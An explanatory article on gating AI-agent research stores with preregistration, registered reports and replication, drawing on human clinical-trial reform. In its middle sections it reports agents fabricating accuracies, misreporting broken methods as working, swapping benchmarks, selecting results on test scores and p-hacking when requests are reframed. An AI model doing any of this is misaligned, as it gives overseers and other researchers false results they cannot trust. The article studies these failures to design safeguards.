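# Preregistration, registered reports and required replication for research done by AI agents

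## Why shared results need a gate, and what the replication crisis offers

Preregistration, registered reports and required replication are procedures for keeping false results out of the scientific literature. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics adopted them over roughly the past two decades, as it became clear that many published findings did not hold when other teams repeated the studies. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and analysis plan, with a timestamp, before anyone can see the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the study for publication before the results exist. Required replication means that a finding counts as established only after a repeat of the study has found it again.

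AI agents, language-model programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do research. They run experiments, write reports and upload them to a shared store, such as a preprint server, log or database, where other agents look for results to build on. A false result does more harm in a shared store than if it stays with its author, because later experiments start from it. A gate is a check that a result must pass before it counts as established in the store. Human science has tried several kinds of gate, and it is an open question which of them would work for agents.

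### AgentRxiv, a store without a gate

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduced an early shared store in March 2025, a preprint server for "agent laboratories". Each laboratory is a team of language-model agents, with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer, that reads the literature, writes and runs code, and produces a paper. Every other laboratory could read a paper as soon as it was uploaded. Laboratories searched the server by similarity of meaning and received the closest matches.

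Schmidgall and Moor asked the laboratories to find better ways to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, so that it would score higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before writing each new paper, a laboratory read five earlier papers from AgentRxiv and five from arXiv, the server human researchers use. Over 40 papers, the best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the experimenters cut off access to the agents' own earlier papers, accuracy stalled at just under 74%. Three laboratories working in parallel and reading one another's papers reached 79.8%. Sharing clearly helped, so a gate that slows it has a downside.

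The same experiment shows what can get into an open store. Some papers contained results that did not match the experiment behind them. A module that repaired broken code sometimes deleted the core of the method to remove an error, or left a placeholder where the algorithm should have been. Agents sometimes wrote code that printed realistic-looking accuracies drawn from random numbers. In one case, the method depended on a sampling setting that the chosen model did not allow. The agent removed the setting, which made the method meaningless, and then wrote the paper as if the method had worked.

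Schmidgall and Moor dealt with this by having people read the code and the output before they reported any accuracy. That protected the figures in their own publication, but it didn't help a laboratory that had already retrieved a bad paper, since papers were readable as soon as they were uploaded. People also could not keep up these checks at scale, because a paper took an average of 1.36 hours and $3.11 to produce, far less than the expert time needed to check one.

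### What newer stores ask for

Several stores that opened in 2026 still require very little of submissions. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, requires a human author to commit to having checked the work for accuracy. The design in *ClawXiv* (2026) has only mechanical checks: the files must be well formed and compile, the signature must be valid, and the content must meet a narrow set of minimum safety requirements. It leaves quality to authors and readers.

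ClawInstitute, a more ambitious project, opened in March 2026. Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) presents it as a research exchange where agents publish ideas and challenge claims. The agents can test those claims with more than a thousand scientific tools. But according to *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026), the criticism comes after an agent posts, when others object and the first agent adjusts. Agent4Science, which UChicago DSI describes as a social network where agents share, review and debate papers, works in much the same way. On the platform in *AiraXiv* (2026), AI reviews accompany a paper as signals of its quality.

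Other stores use reviewers' opinions as a gate. In Station, the research environment from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), one reviewer agent decides which papers enter the archive, following instructions modelled on the guidelines for workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. ClawHub's *MoltSci* requires five favourable reviews from other agents. ClawReview accepts a paper after enough positive agent reviews, though its founder concedes in *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers* that most agent-written papers still lack novelty and scientific judgment.

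MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, has the most elaborate arrangement of this kind. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, software enforces five rules and there is no editor-in-chief. Agents earn the credits they need to publish by writing reviews that an editor finds adequate. The journal tries to mix models from several developers on each review panel, and it keeps a downloadable public record of all the agents' submissions, reviews and decisions.

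A reviewer who reads only a report sees only the numbers its author chose to include, so a favourable review does not show that those numbers are real. AgentRxiv's laboratories scored their own draft papers on NeurIPS criteria and kept the highest-scoring one, and Schmidgall and Moor suspect that this step rewarded drafts with higher, sometimes invented, results. Ada Fang, who leads ClawInstitute, told John that AI models tend to be alike and too agreeable. MoltJournal's mixed panels are a sensible way to address the similarity, but they do not give reviewers any new data.

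Two systems come closer to testing the result itself. According to Playbooks, a directory of agent skills, each result on AgentArxiv can pass seven milestones, including runnable code and independent replication, and agents can earn bounties for repeating one another's work. But an agent can publish a paper before reaching any of these milestones. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that records every completed experiment, including failures, in a shared log. The team starts new experiments from its best model so far, the "champion". If a new model's gain is within the measured noise, the agents must retrain it from a second random seed and see the gain again before it can become champion. Gao and colleagues list independent replication and hidden test sets among the safeguards they did not evaluate.

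The split between log and champion is useful because it separates posting a result from relying on it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped every submitter at two new papers a month, as a temporary measure while its moderation adapts. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) accepts that the volume is a problem but would rather make the status of each contribution visible than have fewer people publish. A gate that follows this approach leaves the store open to all results and controls only which ones are labelled "established".

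### How a false result passes an honest test

Most of the problems that the reforms in human science address are subtler than invented numbers and can occur even when every number is real.

A *false positive* is a reported effect that does not exist. For example, a new prompting technique that does nothing may still score three points above the baseline on a given set of questions because a few extra answers were right by chance. Researchers commonly set their statistical tests so that a non-existent effect has a 5% chance of passing. If they test 100 useless techniques once each, about five will look useful.

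*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect that does exist. Take a technique that really lifts accuracy from 70% to 73%, and compare it with the baseline on two separate sets of 500 questions. Chance differences between two such scores are typically around three points, as large as the effect itself, so the study's power is only about 18%. Reaching the customary 80% would take around 3,500 questions in each set. (Giving both methods the same questions helps, by an amount that depends on how often they fail on the same ones.)

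*P-hacking* means trying several analyses and reporting one because its result is favourable. The name comes from the p-value, the statistic that decides whether a test passes. An agent might compare the technique with the baseline on all problems, then on algebra only, then on hard problems only, then without the runs that timed out, and report the algebra result because that one passed. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent told to find an improvement will tend to stop when it has found one.

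*Multiplicity* is the growth in false positives as more tests are run. With 20 independent tests at a 5% threshold and no real effects, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must pass at 0.25%, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. Multiplicity can produce false positives even when no one p-hacks or otherwise misbehaves. If 20 laboratories each test one useless idea once, and only the laboratory with a positive result uploads a paper, the store ends up with the same false positive.

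The correction works only if somebody knows how many tests were run, and papers usually omit that number. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper with a package that agents can run, in which failed experiments and rejected hypotheses stay on record and every claim is tied to its raw output. This is easier to ask of agents than of people, because agents leave logs anyway. The need is also greater with agents, because at AgentRxiv's average price, one could produce 20 versions of a study for about $62 and upload the best.

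*Exploratory* analysis searches for a hypothesis, while *confirmatory* analysis tests one fixed beforehand. An agent that notices in its logs that a technique seems to help with geometry is exploring. If it then writes down "this technique raises accuracy on geometry problems" and tries the technique on geometry problems it has never used, it is doing confirmatory analysis. Both analyses may use the same statistical test, but the 5% error rate holds only for the confirmatory one.

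One real example is Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, the best technique in AgentRxiv. It has the model reason along several paths and combines the answers using signals of confidence. It performed best in a long search over 500 mathematics problems, and on those same problems it improved on the baseline by 11.4% in relative terms. Schmidgall and Moor then tested it on three other sets of questions. With the same small model, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.8% on one general test, from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions, and from 36.4% to 38.9% on graduate-level science. Selection on the mathematics problems cannot account for those gains, so the technique probably has some real effect. Across five models and all four sets, however, the average gain was only 3.3%, and accuracy on the science questions fell slightly. Stronger models have less room to improve, which may explain part of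 the difference between the average gain and the original 11.4%. Still, a laboratory that found only the 11.4% figure in the store would expect too much from the technique.

### What fills the store: 1,000 hypotheses

Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, 80 of the true ones pass. With a 5% false positive rate, 45 of the 900 false ones also pass. Of the 125 results the store accepts, 80 (64%) are true.

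Now suppose the agents search through analyses until something passes, and this raises the false positive rate to 54%, a figure from an experiment with agents that tested without a fixed plan. Then 486 false results pass alongside the 80 true ones, and the true share falls to 14%. Only about 15 independent tries, each with a 5% false positive rate, are enough to reach 54%.

If *t* is the share of hypotheses that are true, *w* the power and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of results entering the shared record that are true is *tw* / (*tw* + (1 − *t*)*f*). The inputs here are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of agents' hypotheses are true, and the answer depends heavily on the inputs.

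| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Power | False positive rate | True results accepted | False results accepted | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 100 | 80% | 54% | 80 | 486 | 14% |
| 100 | 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 500 | 80% | 5% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The bottom row deserves attention. Agents that test long shots, with one true hypothesis in a hundred, fill the store with mostly false results even if they never p-hack. (The 54% row is slightly too harsh, because searching also helps true effects to pass. If all 100 got through, the true share would be 17%.)

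Reusing results compounds their errors. Suppose a new experiment relies on three accepted results, each independently true or false. If 64% of accepted results are true, all three will be true about 26% of the time, but if only 14% are true, this falls to about 0.3%.

### The replication crisis and the reforms

Human scientists learned about the share of their published findings that are true by repeating studies. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats produced one, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large. SCORE, a later and larger project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers across the social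 and behavioural sciences. A little over half of the claims and about half of the papers held up.

A replication can miss a real effect because it has too little statistical power or samples a different population, so these rates do not directly measure the share of false findings. But the gap is too wide for those two causes to explain fully, and search and selective publication of the kind in the calculation above would produce a similar gap.

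The reforms act on different parts of that calculation. Preregistration brings the false positive rate back towards its nominal 5%, because an analyst who has committed to one test can no longer pick the most favourable of 15. It works only if someone compares the final report with the plan. Registered reports lower the false positive rate in the same way, and they also remove the selection of positive results, because the journal has agreed to publish whatever the result.

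Held-out replication tests the final claim on data kept from the researcher or agent during the search. A pattern that arose by chance in the first data has no particular reason to appear in the second. How much one such replication raises the share of claims that are true depends on whether its errors are independent of the original's. In an independent rerun, another agent or team repeats the study with its own code or its own data, which also guards against mistakes in the original program.

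All of this is slow and expensive for people. But if an agent can run a computational study for a few dollars, it can repeat the study for about the same amount.

### Three things that "replication" can mean

The problems a repeat can catch depend on what it changes. *Re-execution*, which changes nothing, means running the same code on the same data to check whether it produces the same numbers. It would expose an AgentRxiv paper whose numbers no program ever produced. It could miss the program that prints random accuracies, because that program would print plausible accuracies again, and identical ones if its random seed were fixed.

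*Reimplementation* keeps the data and replaces the code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents do this for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. They masked the numerical results, and the agents had to recover them by writing the analysis from scratch. The best agents were quite successful. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, likewise prompted coding agents to replicate computational claims from the papers' materials alone. An agent that implemented the stated method would soon find out that the original code had used random numbers instead. But if a result came from chance patterns in the data, reimplementation will reproduce it.

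Only *replication on new data* tests whether the effect extends beyond the cases in which someone first saw it. In AutoScientists, the agents retrain the model with a second seed, which tests for luck in the training, but they score it with the same evaluation, so this isn't replication on new data.

Even new data do not protect against a shared flaw, an error in both the original study and its rerun that makes them agree on a false result. Two agents might use an answer key with the same mistakes, or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Fang's concern about the similarity of AI models used as reviewers also applies here.

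### Results that need no such gate

Some results can go straight into a shared store. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and it either accepts or rejects the proof. Statistical power and false positive rates do not apply to this check, and the number of attempts does not matter. If an agent tries a million candidate proofs and submits the only one that Lean accepts, the theorem is still true.

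Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the one the author announces. Torres reports a mismatch between the Lean formalization in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication and the theorem stated in the text. A reader can find such a mismatch by comparing the two statements, without repeating any of the work.

An experiment has no equivalent. Its result is a claim about cases outside the sample, and the code and data can't settle whether those cases will behave the same way. The result's strength as evidence also depends on how it was found. An accuracy of 78.2% is stronger evidence if it came from the only method tried than if it was the best of 40, but a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

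## How agents select results when no plan is fixed: three experiments

An agent can favour a result by choosing convenient data, switching to an easier measure of success, reporting only its best run, or describing a weak result as strong. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested for these practices in agents that were not held to a plan. The earliest examined systems that write whole machine learning papers. The two later ones gave coding agents real social science data and varied the instructions.

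### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Agent Laboratory is the software behind AgentRxiv's laboratories. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones.

The training data of the language models inside these systems may have included any public dataset, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes. A hidden rule, such as "there are exactly three triangles and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The systems had to train a model to predict the labels. They received training data to fit the model, validation data to compare versions of it, and test data, which researchers are supposed to use only once, for the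 final score.

The audit of benchmark choice asked each system to pick four datasets from a list of 20, which varied in difficulty and had meaningless names. The list showed the best score so far for each dataset, and easier datasets had higher scores. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it picked the first four datasets, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 responded to the scores, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the scores were shown and 18% when they were not.

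*Data leakage* means that information from the test data reaches the model during training. To check for it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random without telling the systems. Even a model that learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. Six of 40 runs scored above these limits, five of them by The AI Scientist v2, which reported three perfect scores. These scores arose because the systems had replaced the benchmark with data they made themselves or used only a subset of the benchmark, not because of leakage. Some of the papers didn't mention the change.

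For *metric misuse*, the systems could choose between two equally sensible measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many colours. Errors planted in the test labels lowered one measure, so a system selecting for better results would report the other. Neither system did this consistently. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported some other measure instead of either in 16 of 40 runs. This looks more like carelessness than bias, but a reader still can't tell why a paper reports a particular measure.

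The clearest fault was *post-hoc selection*, choosing what to report after seeing how it scored. Both systems run many experiments and score them with an internal reward function to decide which to keep. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test data would have made the same choices as before. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the originally top-ranked candidate in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the bottom-ranked one, which now had the highest test score, in 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory shifted less, falling from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top candidate and rising from 1% to 10% for the bottom one.

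Preferring a method that does well on test data can be reasonable, since strong training scores with weak test scores often mean that a model has memorised its examples. But the paper misleads readers if it then reports the same test score as if it were a fresh measurement. Suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate, and an agent tries each on 500 questions. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 72.4% on average, and the best of 40 about 74.4%. Larger test sets reduce this inflation. With 10,000 test items, as in this experiment, the best of five would gain only about half a point.

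### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could catch these faults. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions specific to each fault and had it judge 200 projects per fault. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand, for example by editing the code and logs so that the training data included the test set. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

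| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. A stronger model would probably get more out of the logs, but no model or human can recover omitted runs from the paper alone. This is a good reason for a shared store to require logs and code, whichever model does the auditing.

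Logs alone are not enough, however. A 30% false alarm rate is tolerable when half the projects are faulty, but if only one in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. The auditor's task is hard partly because it has to judge whether a choice was suspicious. With a plan on file, it would only have to check whether the agent followed the plan.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

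The two AI scientist systems selected favourable results without being asked to. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tests what happens when the user wants a particular answer. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, used the data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect to estimate each effect again. Each agent ran ten times on each paper with each of eight prompt versions, for a total of 640 sessions.

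Neutral prompts produced estimates close to the published ones. When prompts openly pressed for a significant result, the agents tended to refuse, and some called the request scientific misconduct. They complied when the prompt presented the same search as responsible reporting of uncertainty and asked for the upper bound of the plausible estimates. Both agents then wrote code that tried many specifications (combinations of sample, control variables and statistical method) and reported the most extreme result, which in some cases tripled the effect. Estimates from randomised experiments moved less than those from observational studies because randomised experiments leave the analyst far fewer choices.

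Reporting an upper bound is legitimate if it is labeled as one, but it would be misleading if a shared store recorded it as the estimate. The result also shows that a gate can't rely much on refusals, which seem to depend on whether a request sounds like cheating. Most agents in a research system never receive a request that sounds like cheating. They receive something like the AgentRxiv task, to find a method that scores higher, which also rewards a search for the largest number.

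### Estimates and verdicts

The third experiment separated the numbers an agent computes from what it concludes about them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reused a well-known study in which Breznau and colleagues gave 73 human research teams the same survey data and hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and few teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

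Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the task 20 times under each set of instructions. In every run, the agent first wrote a research design without touching the data, then carried out the analysis and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. Nobody required the agent to follow its own design.

An *estimate* is the number produced by one statistical model, here the size and direction of immigration's effect on support for a policy. A *verdict* is the answer to the research question. Turning many estimates into one verdict requires a decision rule, such as "the hypothesis has support if at least four of the six policy areas show a significant negative effect". Without a rule, an agent with 50 mixed estimates can defend almost any verdict.

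One set of instructions was neutral. Another, the confirmatory set, told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs with the verdict "support" | 10% | 90% | 15% | 25% |

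The small changes in the estimates and the change in Codex's verdicts could be due to chance, but Claude Code's verdicts went from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. Someone who checked only the regression tables would have found almost nothing wrong.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained a rule, and none of those 11 runs ended in "support". Under the confirmatory instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended in "support". But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Eighteen of the 20 runs under the confirmatory instruction ended in "support", so at least six of the eight with a rule did too. A written rule therefore gave little protection when the agent given that instruction also applied the rule. In three runs the agent visibly loosened its standard,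 and in one of these it adopted a new rule after seeing the results, based on how many effects pointed in the expected direction. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under neutral instructions.

A milder instruction had much less effect. When the prompt told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, their average estimates hardly moved. "Support" verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. Human researchers may be more influenced by their beliefs. Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed the 73 teams and linked researchers' own views on immigration to the models they chose and the effects they reported.

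### How varied the agents' methods were

Alizadeh and colleagues found variety in how agents analyse data, which lessens the worry that a store could fill with results that agree only because they share a method. Claude Code averaged 53 specifications per run and Codex 18, while a sample of 20 human teams averaged 16. Among some 857,000 pairs of models from different groups (human teams, Claude Code and Codex), none matched on all 174 coded decisions.

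They conclude that Claude Code exceeds human diversity and Codex matches it, but this overstates Codex's diversity, because the number of specifications is a poor measure of how different they are. On a scale where 1 means that two models make identical choices, the typical similarity between two models from human teams was 0.45. It was about the same for Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. The two agents were also more like each other (0.55) than either was like the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code, 0.45 for Codex). Half of Claude Code's runs used the same set of 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

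Other experiments suggest less variety. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) had AI models repeat an exercise that 164 human teams had done, and found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites two studies in which AI analysts' results varied less than people's. The amount of variety probably depends on the task and the agent. For a shared store, it is safer to assume that 20 agreeing runs of one agent are weaker evidence than 20 agreeing human teams, and that switching to another company's agent only partly makes up the difference.

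### Where the experiments agree, and what may not last

Asher and colleagues found that a reworded prompt could triple an estimate, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that a confirmatory prompt barely changed the estimates. The results are compatible because Asher and colleagues looked at the estimate an agent reported, and Alizadeh and colleagues looked at every estimate it computed. An agent can change which of 53 estimates it reports without changing the estimates themselves. Even under neutral instructions, a typical Claude Code run contained about ten estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis, so an agent looking for support did not need to produce more.

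In all three experiments, selection happened after the agent had several results to choose from. In the AI scientist systems, a scoring step with access to the test results triggered it, and with the coding agents, the wording of the request did. None of the experiments measured a false positive rate, which requires data known to contain no effect.

The refusals are the finding least likely to carry over to other models. *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026) reports a test of whether models would help with academic fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 produced usable fraudulent material about 1% of the time, and Grok-3 more than 30%. Refusals in conversation may also be weak evidence of how a model will act during a task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) put coding agents under pressure and found a gap between what some models said they would do and what they did.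 Two Claude models showed almost no gap, openly reporting the conflict built into their task in 238 of 240 episodes. Yet Claude Code's verdicts reversed in the many-analyst experiment while Codex's held fairly steady, which suggests that good behaviour in one setting doesn't reliably predict good behaviour in another, even within one family of models.

Greater ability may not help either. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared 14 leading models and found that the most accurate models under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure.

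Agent Laboratory's tendency to take the first four items on a list may well disappear with better models, but selection on test scores follows from the system's design. As long as the step that chooses what to report can see the test results, a more capable model will only find the highest score more efficiently.

### What a gate has to fix in advance

The plan should first fix the *tests*, meaning the dataset, the exclusions, the measure of success and the statistical model. Prose alone can leave too much open. In a second experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published paper. When the agents had a description of the statistical model but no code, they got the direction and significance right for more than 90% of the coefficients, but Claude Code matched the exact figures less than 1% of the time. With the original code, both agents matched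 essentially all of them. Much of the gap came from four choices that were missing from the paper and its supplement, such as how to treat a value that marks missing income. Making these choices differently changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. An agent could exploit the same kind of gap in a prose plan, so the plan should include code that runs. It should also include a fingerprint of the data file, to expose any swap for a smaller or synthetic dataset.

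The *decision rule* has to turn the planned estimates into a verdict without further judgement. Because Claude Code departed from rules it had written, a separate program should apply the rule, and that program's output should determine the label in the store. The agent can still write the discussion freely.

A gate also needs a record of everything tried, since a plan can't prevent extra analyses. Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many specifications as its plans implied, and human teams ran 1.8 times as many. Most of the extras were probably harmless checks, but a correction for multiplicity requires the full count. The plan can specify beforehand where the record goes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* did not test whether agents would edit their own logs, because its agents had no access to them. The environment that runs the code should therefore write the log somewhere the agent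 has no permission to change it.

The verdict on a claim should rest on the test that the plan named, not on what most of the 53 specifications on file show. Hullman argues that the specifications an analyst happens to try are not a random sample, so the share that agree is not the probability that the claim is true. An agent could also raise that share by adding near-copies of whichever specification worked. The purpose of the full record is to show how much searching was done before the claim was made.

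## Preregistration in human science: clinical trials, economics and psychology

Preregistration has the longest track record of these reforms, because human researchers have been filing plans before seeing their results for more than 20 years. US law requires registration for many clinical trials, and some journals in economics and psychology require it too. These fields differ greatly in what a researcher has to write down and in how likely anyone is to compare the finished paper with the plan.

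### Registration rules for clinical trials, 1997 to 2007

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, traces the first trial registries to the 1960s, when doctors used them to recruit patients. Researchers only later saw them as a way to expose unpublished trials. A 1997 US law required the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to build a public registry of drug trials for serious or life-threatening conditions. Sponsors had to submit their information within 21 days of a protocol's approval, according to Sheehan (2008) in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000. At first it held mainly NIH-funded trials, according to the registry's *History, Policies, and Laws*.

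Medical journals then made registration a condition of publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 to be registered before they enrolled anyone, and gave older trials until 13 September 2005. In 2006 the World Health Organization called for all trials to be registered, with at least 20 items of information for each. In 2007 Congress extended the US law to more kinds of trial and required summary results from some of them. It also added penalties, including the loss of NIH grants and fines of up to $10,000 a day.

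According to a 2003 account by Dickersin and Rennie, cited by Maziarz, ClinicalTrials.gov initially did not require investigators to name a *primary outcome*, the measure that serves as the main test of the treatment, such as deaths within five years. Nor did it require any information about the analysis. Investigators could therefore register a trial then without committing to anything that would limit p-hacking.

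### Large heart-disease trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the trials published before 2000, 57% showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 8% of those published from 2000 onwards. The individual tr
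ials listed in the paper's tables match these figures. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was in the registry before its results came out, a much weaker condition than registration before the trial began. Their tables give the first year of funding for each trial, so readers can split the later group by that year.

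| Trials | Number | Showed a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| Published from 2000, begun before 2000 | 18 | 1 (6%) |
| Published from 2000, begun in 2000 or later | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Most of the later trials began before the registry existed, and they succeeded as rarely as the rest. Registering midway can still constrain investigators who haven't seen their results. But two of the 18 were published in 2000 itself, which left little time for the registry to influence them.

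Other things changed around 2000 as well. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so the drop in positive results probably wasn't caused by later trials comparing new drugs with effective treatments, which would make a benefit harder to show. Industry involvement should have made positive results more likely. Selective publication is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all NHLBI trials of this size get published.

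Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Routine care for heart disease has improved, so a new treatment has less room to add anything. David Gordon of NHLBI told Nature that the early trials may have picked the "low-hanging fruit" (*15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*, republished in Scientific American). NHLBI also became more involved in running its trials. Investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones, while the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones.

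The later trials also tended to measure different outcomes. About half of the earlier trials used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or artery width, where a benefit is easier to show. Only four of the later ones did, and the rest counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. But even among trials that counted such events, the number showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes doesn't explain the drop.

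The later trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that selection played a part. Twelve of the 25 trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to promote that measure after seeing the data, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones. All 25 later papers named a primary outcome, but seven of the 30 earlier ones did not.

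Fixing the primary outcome in advance probably prevented some false positives, but the funder or the trial's protocol may have fixed it regardless of the registry. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show causation. The neurologist Steven Novella went much further, inferring that at least half of the older published trials could be false positives, which would follow only if registration explained the whole drop.

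Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoid confounding by changes over time, and they find much smaller differences. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 trials published in December 2012. Positive results were reported by 52.1% of registered trials and 60.9% of unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and other features, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive. The reduction was almost the same for trials registered late (12%) and on time (13%). If committing in advance were the cause, registering on time should have made more difference.

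Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared 322 trials within reviews of the same treatments. Trials registered late or not at all tended to report larger effects, though the difference could be due to chance. Only a third of the registered trials were registered on time. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of gastroenterology and hepatology trials from 2017 to 2021, found that a fifth of the registered trials were still being registered late.

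### How often trials switched their outcomes

Registering a trial on time doesn't help if authors can report a different outcome and nobody objects. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether anyone would object. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial in five leading medical journals against its protocol or, if no protocol was available, its registry entry. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets authors change outcomes if they say so and give reasons, so Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change as correct reporting.

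Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. A single missing secondary outcome was enough to count, so this figure overstates the problem for the main results. The tr

ials correctly reported 76% of their registered primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, about five per trial, and declared only 14% of all the outcomes they added.

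Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. Doctors could have been using a misreported result for months before any correction appeared.

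Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared 389 registered trials with their publications to see whether changing a primary outcome goes with more favourable results. A third of the trials had changed one, most often by dropping it or failing to label it. Where effects could be calculated, trials with a change reported effects 16% larger on average than trials without one. Selecting outcomes for favourable results would produce this difference, but the evidence is not very robust, because the difference shrank to 4% when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two groups.

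They also had to exclude many trials before making any comparison. Of 559 publications, 92 came from trials registered after completion, and 74 came from trials whose primary outcome was missing or unclear in the registry.

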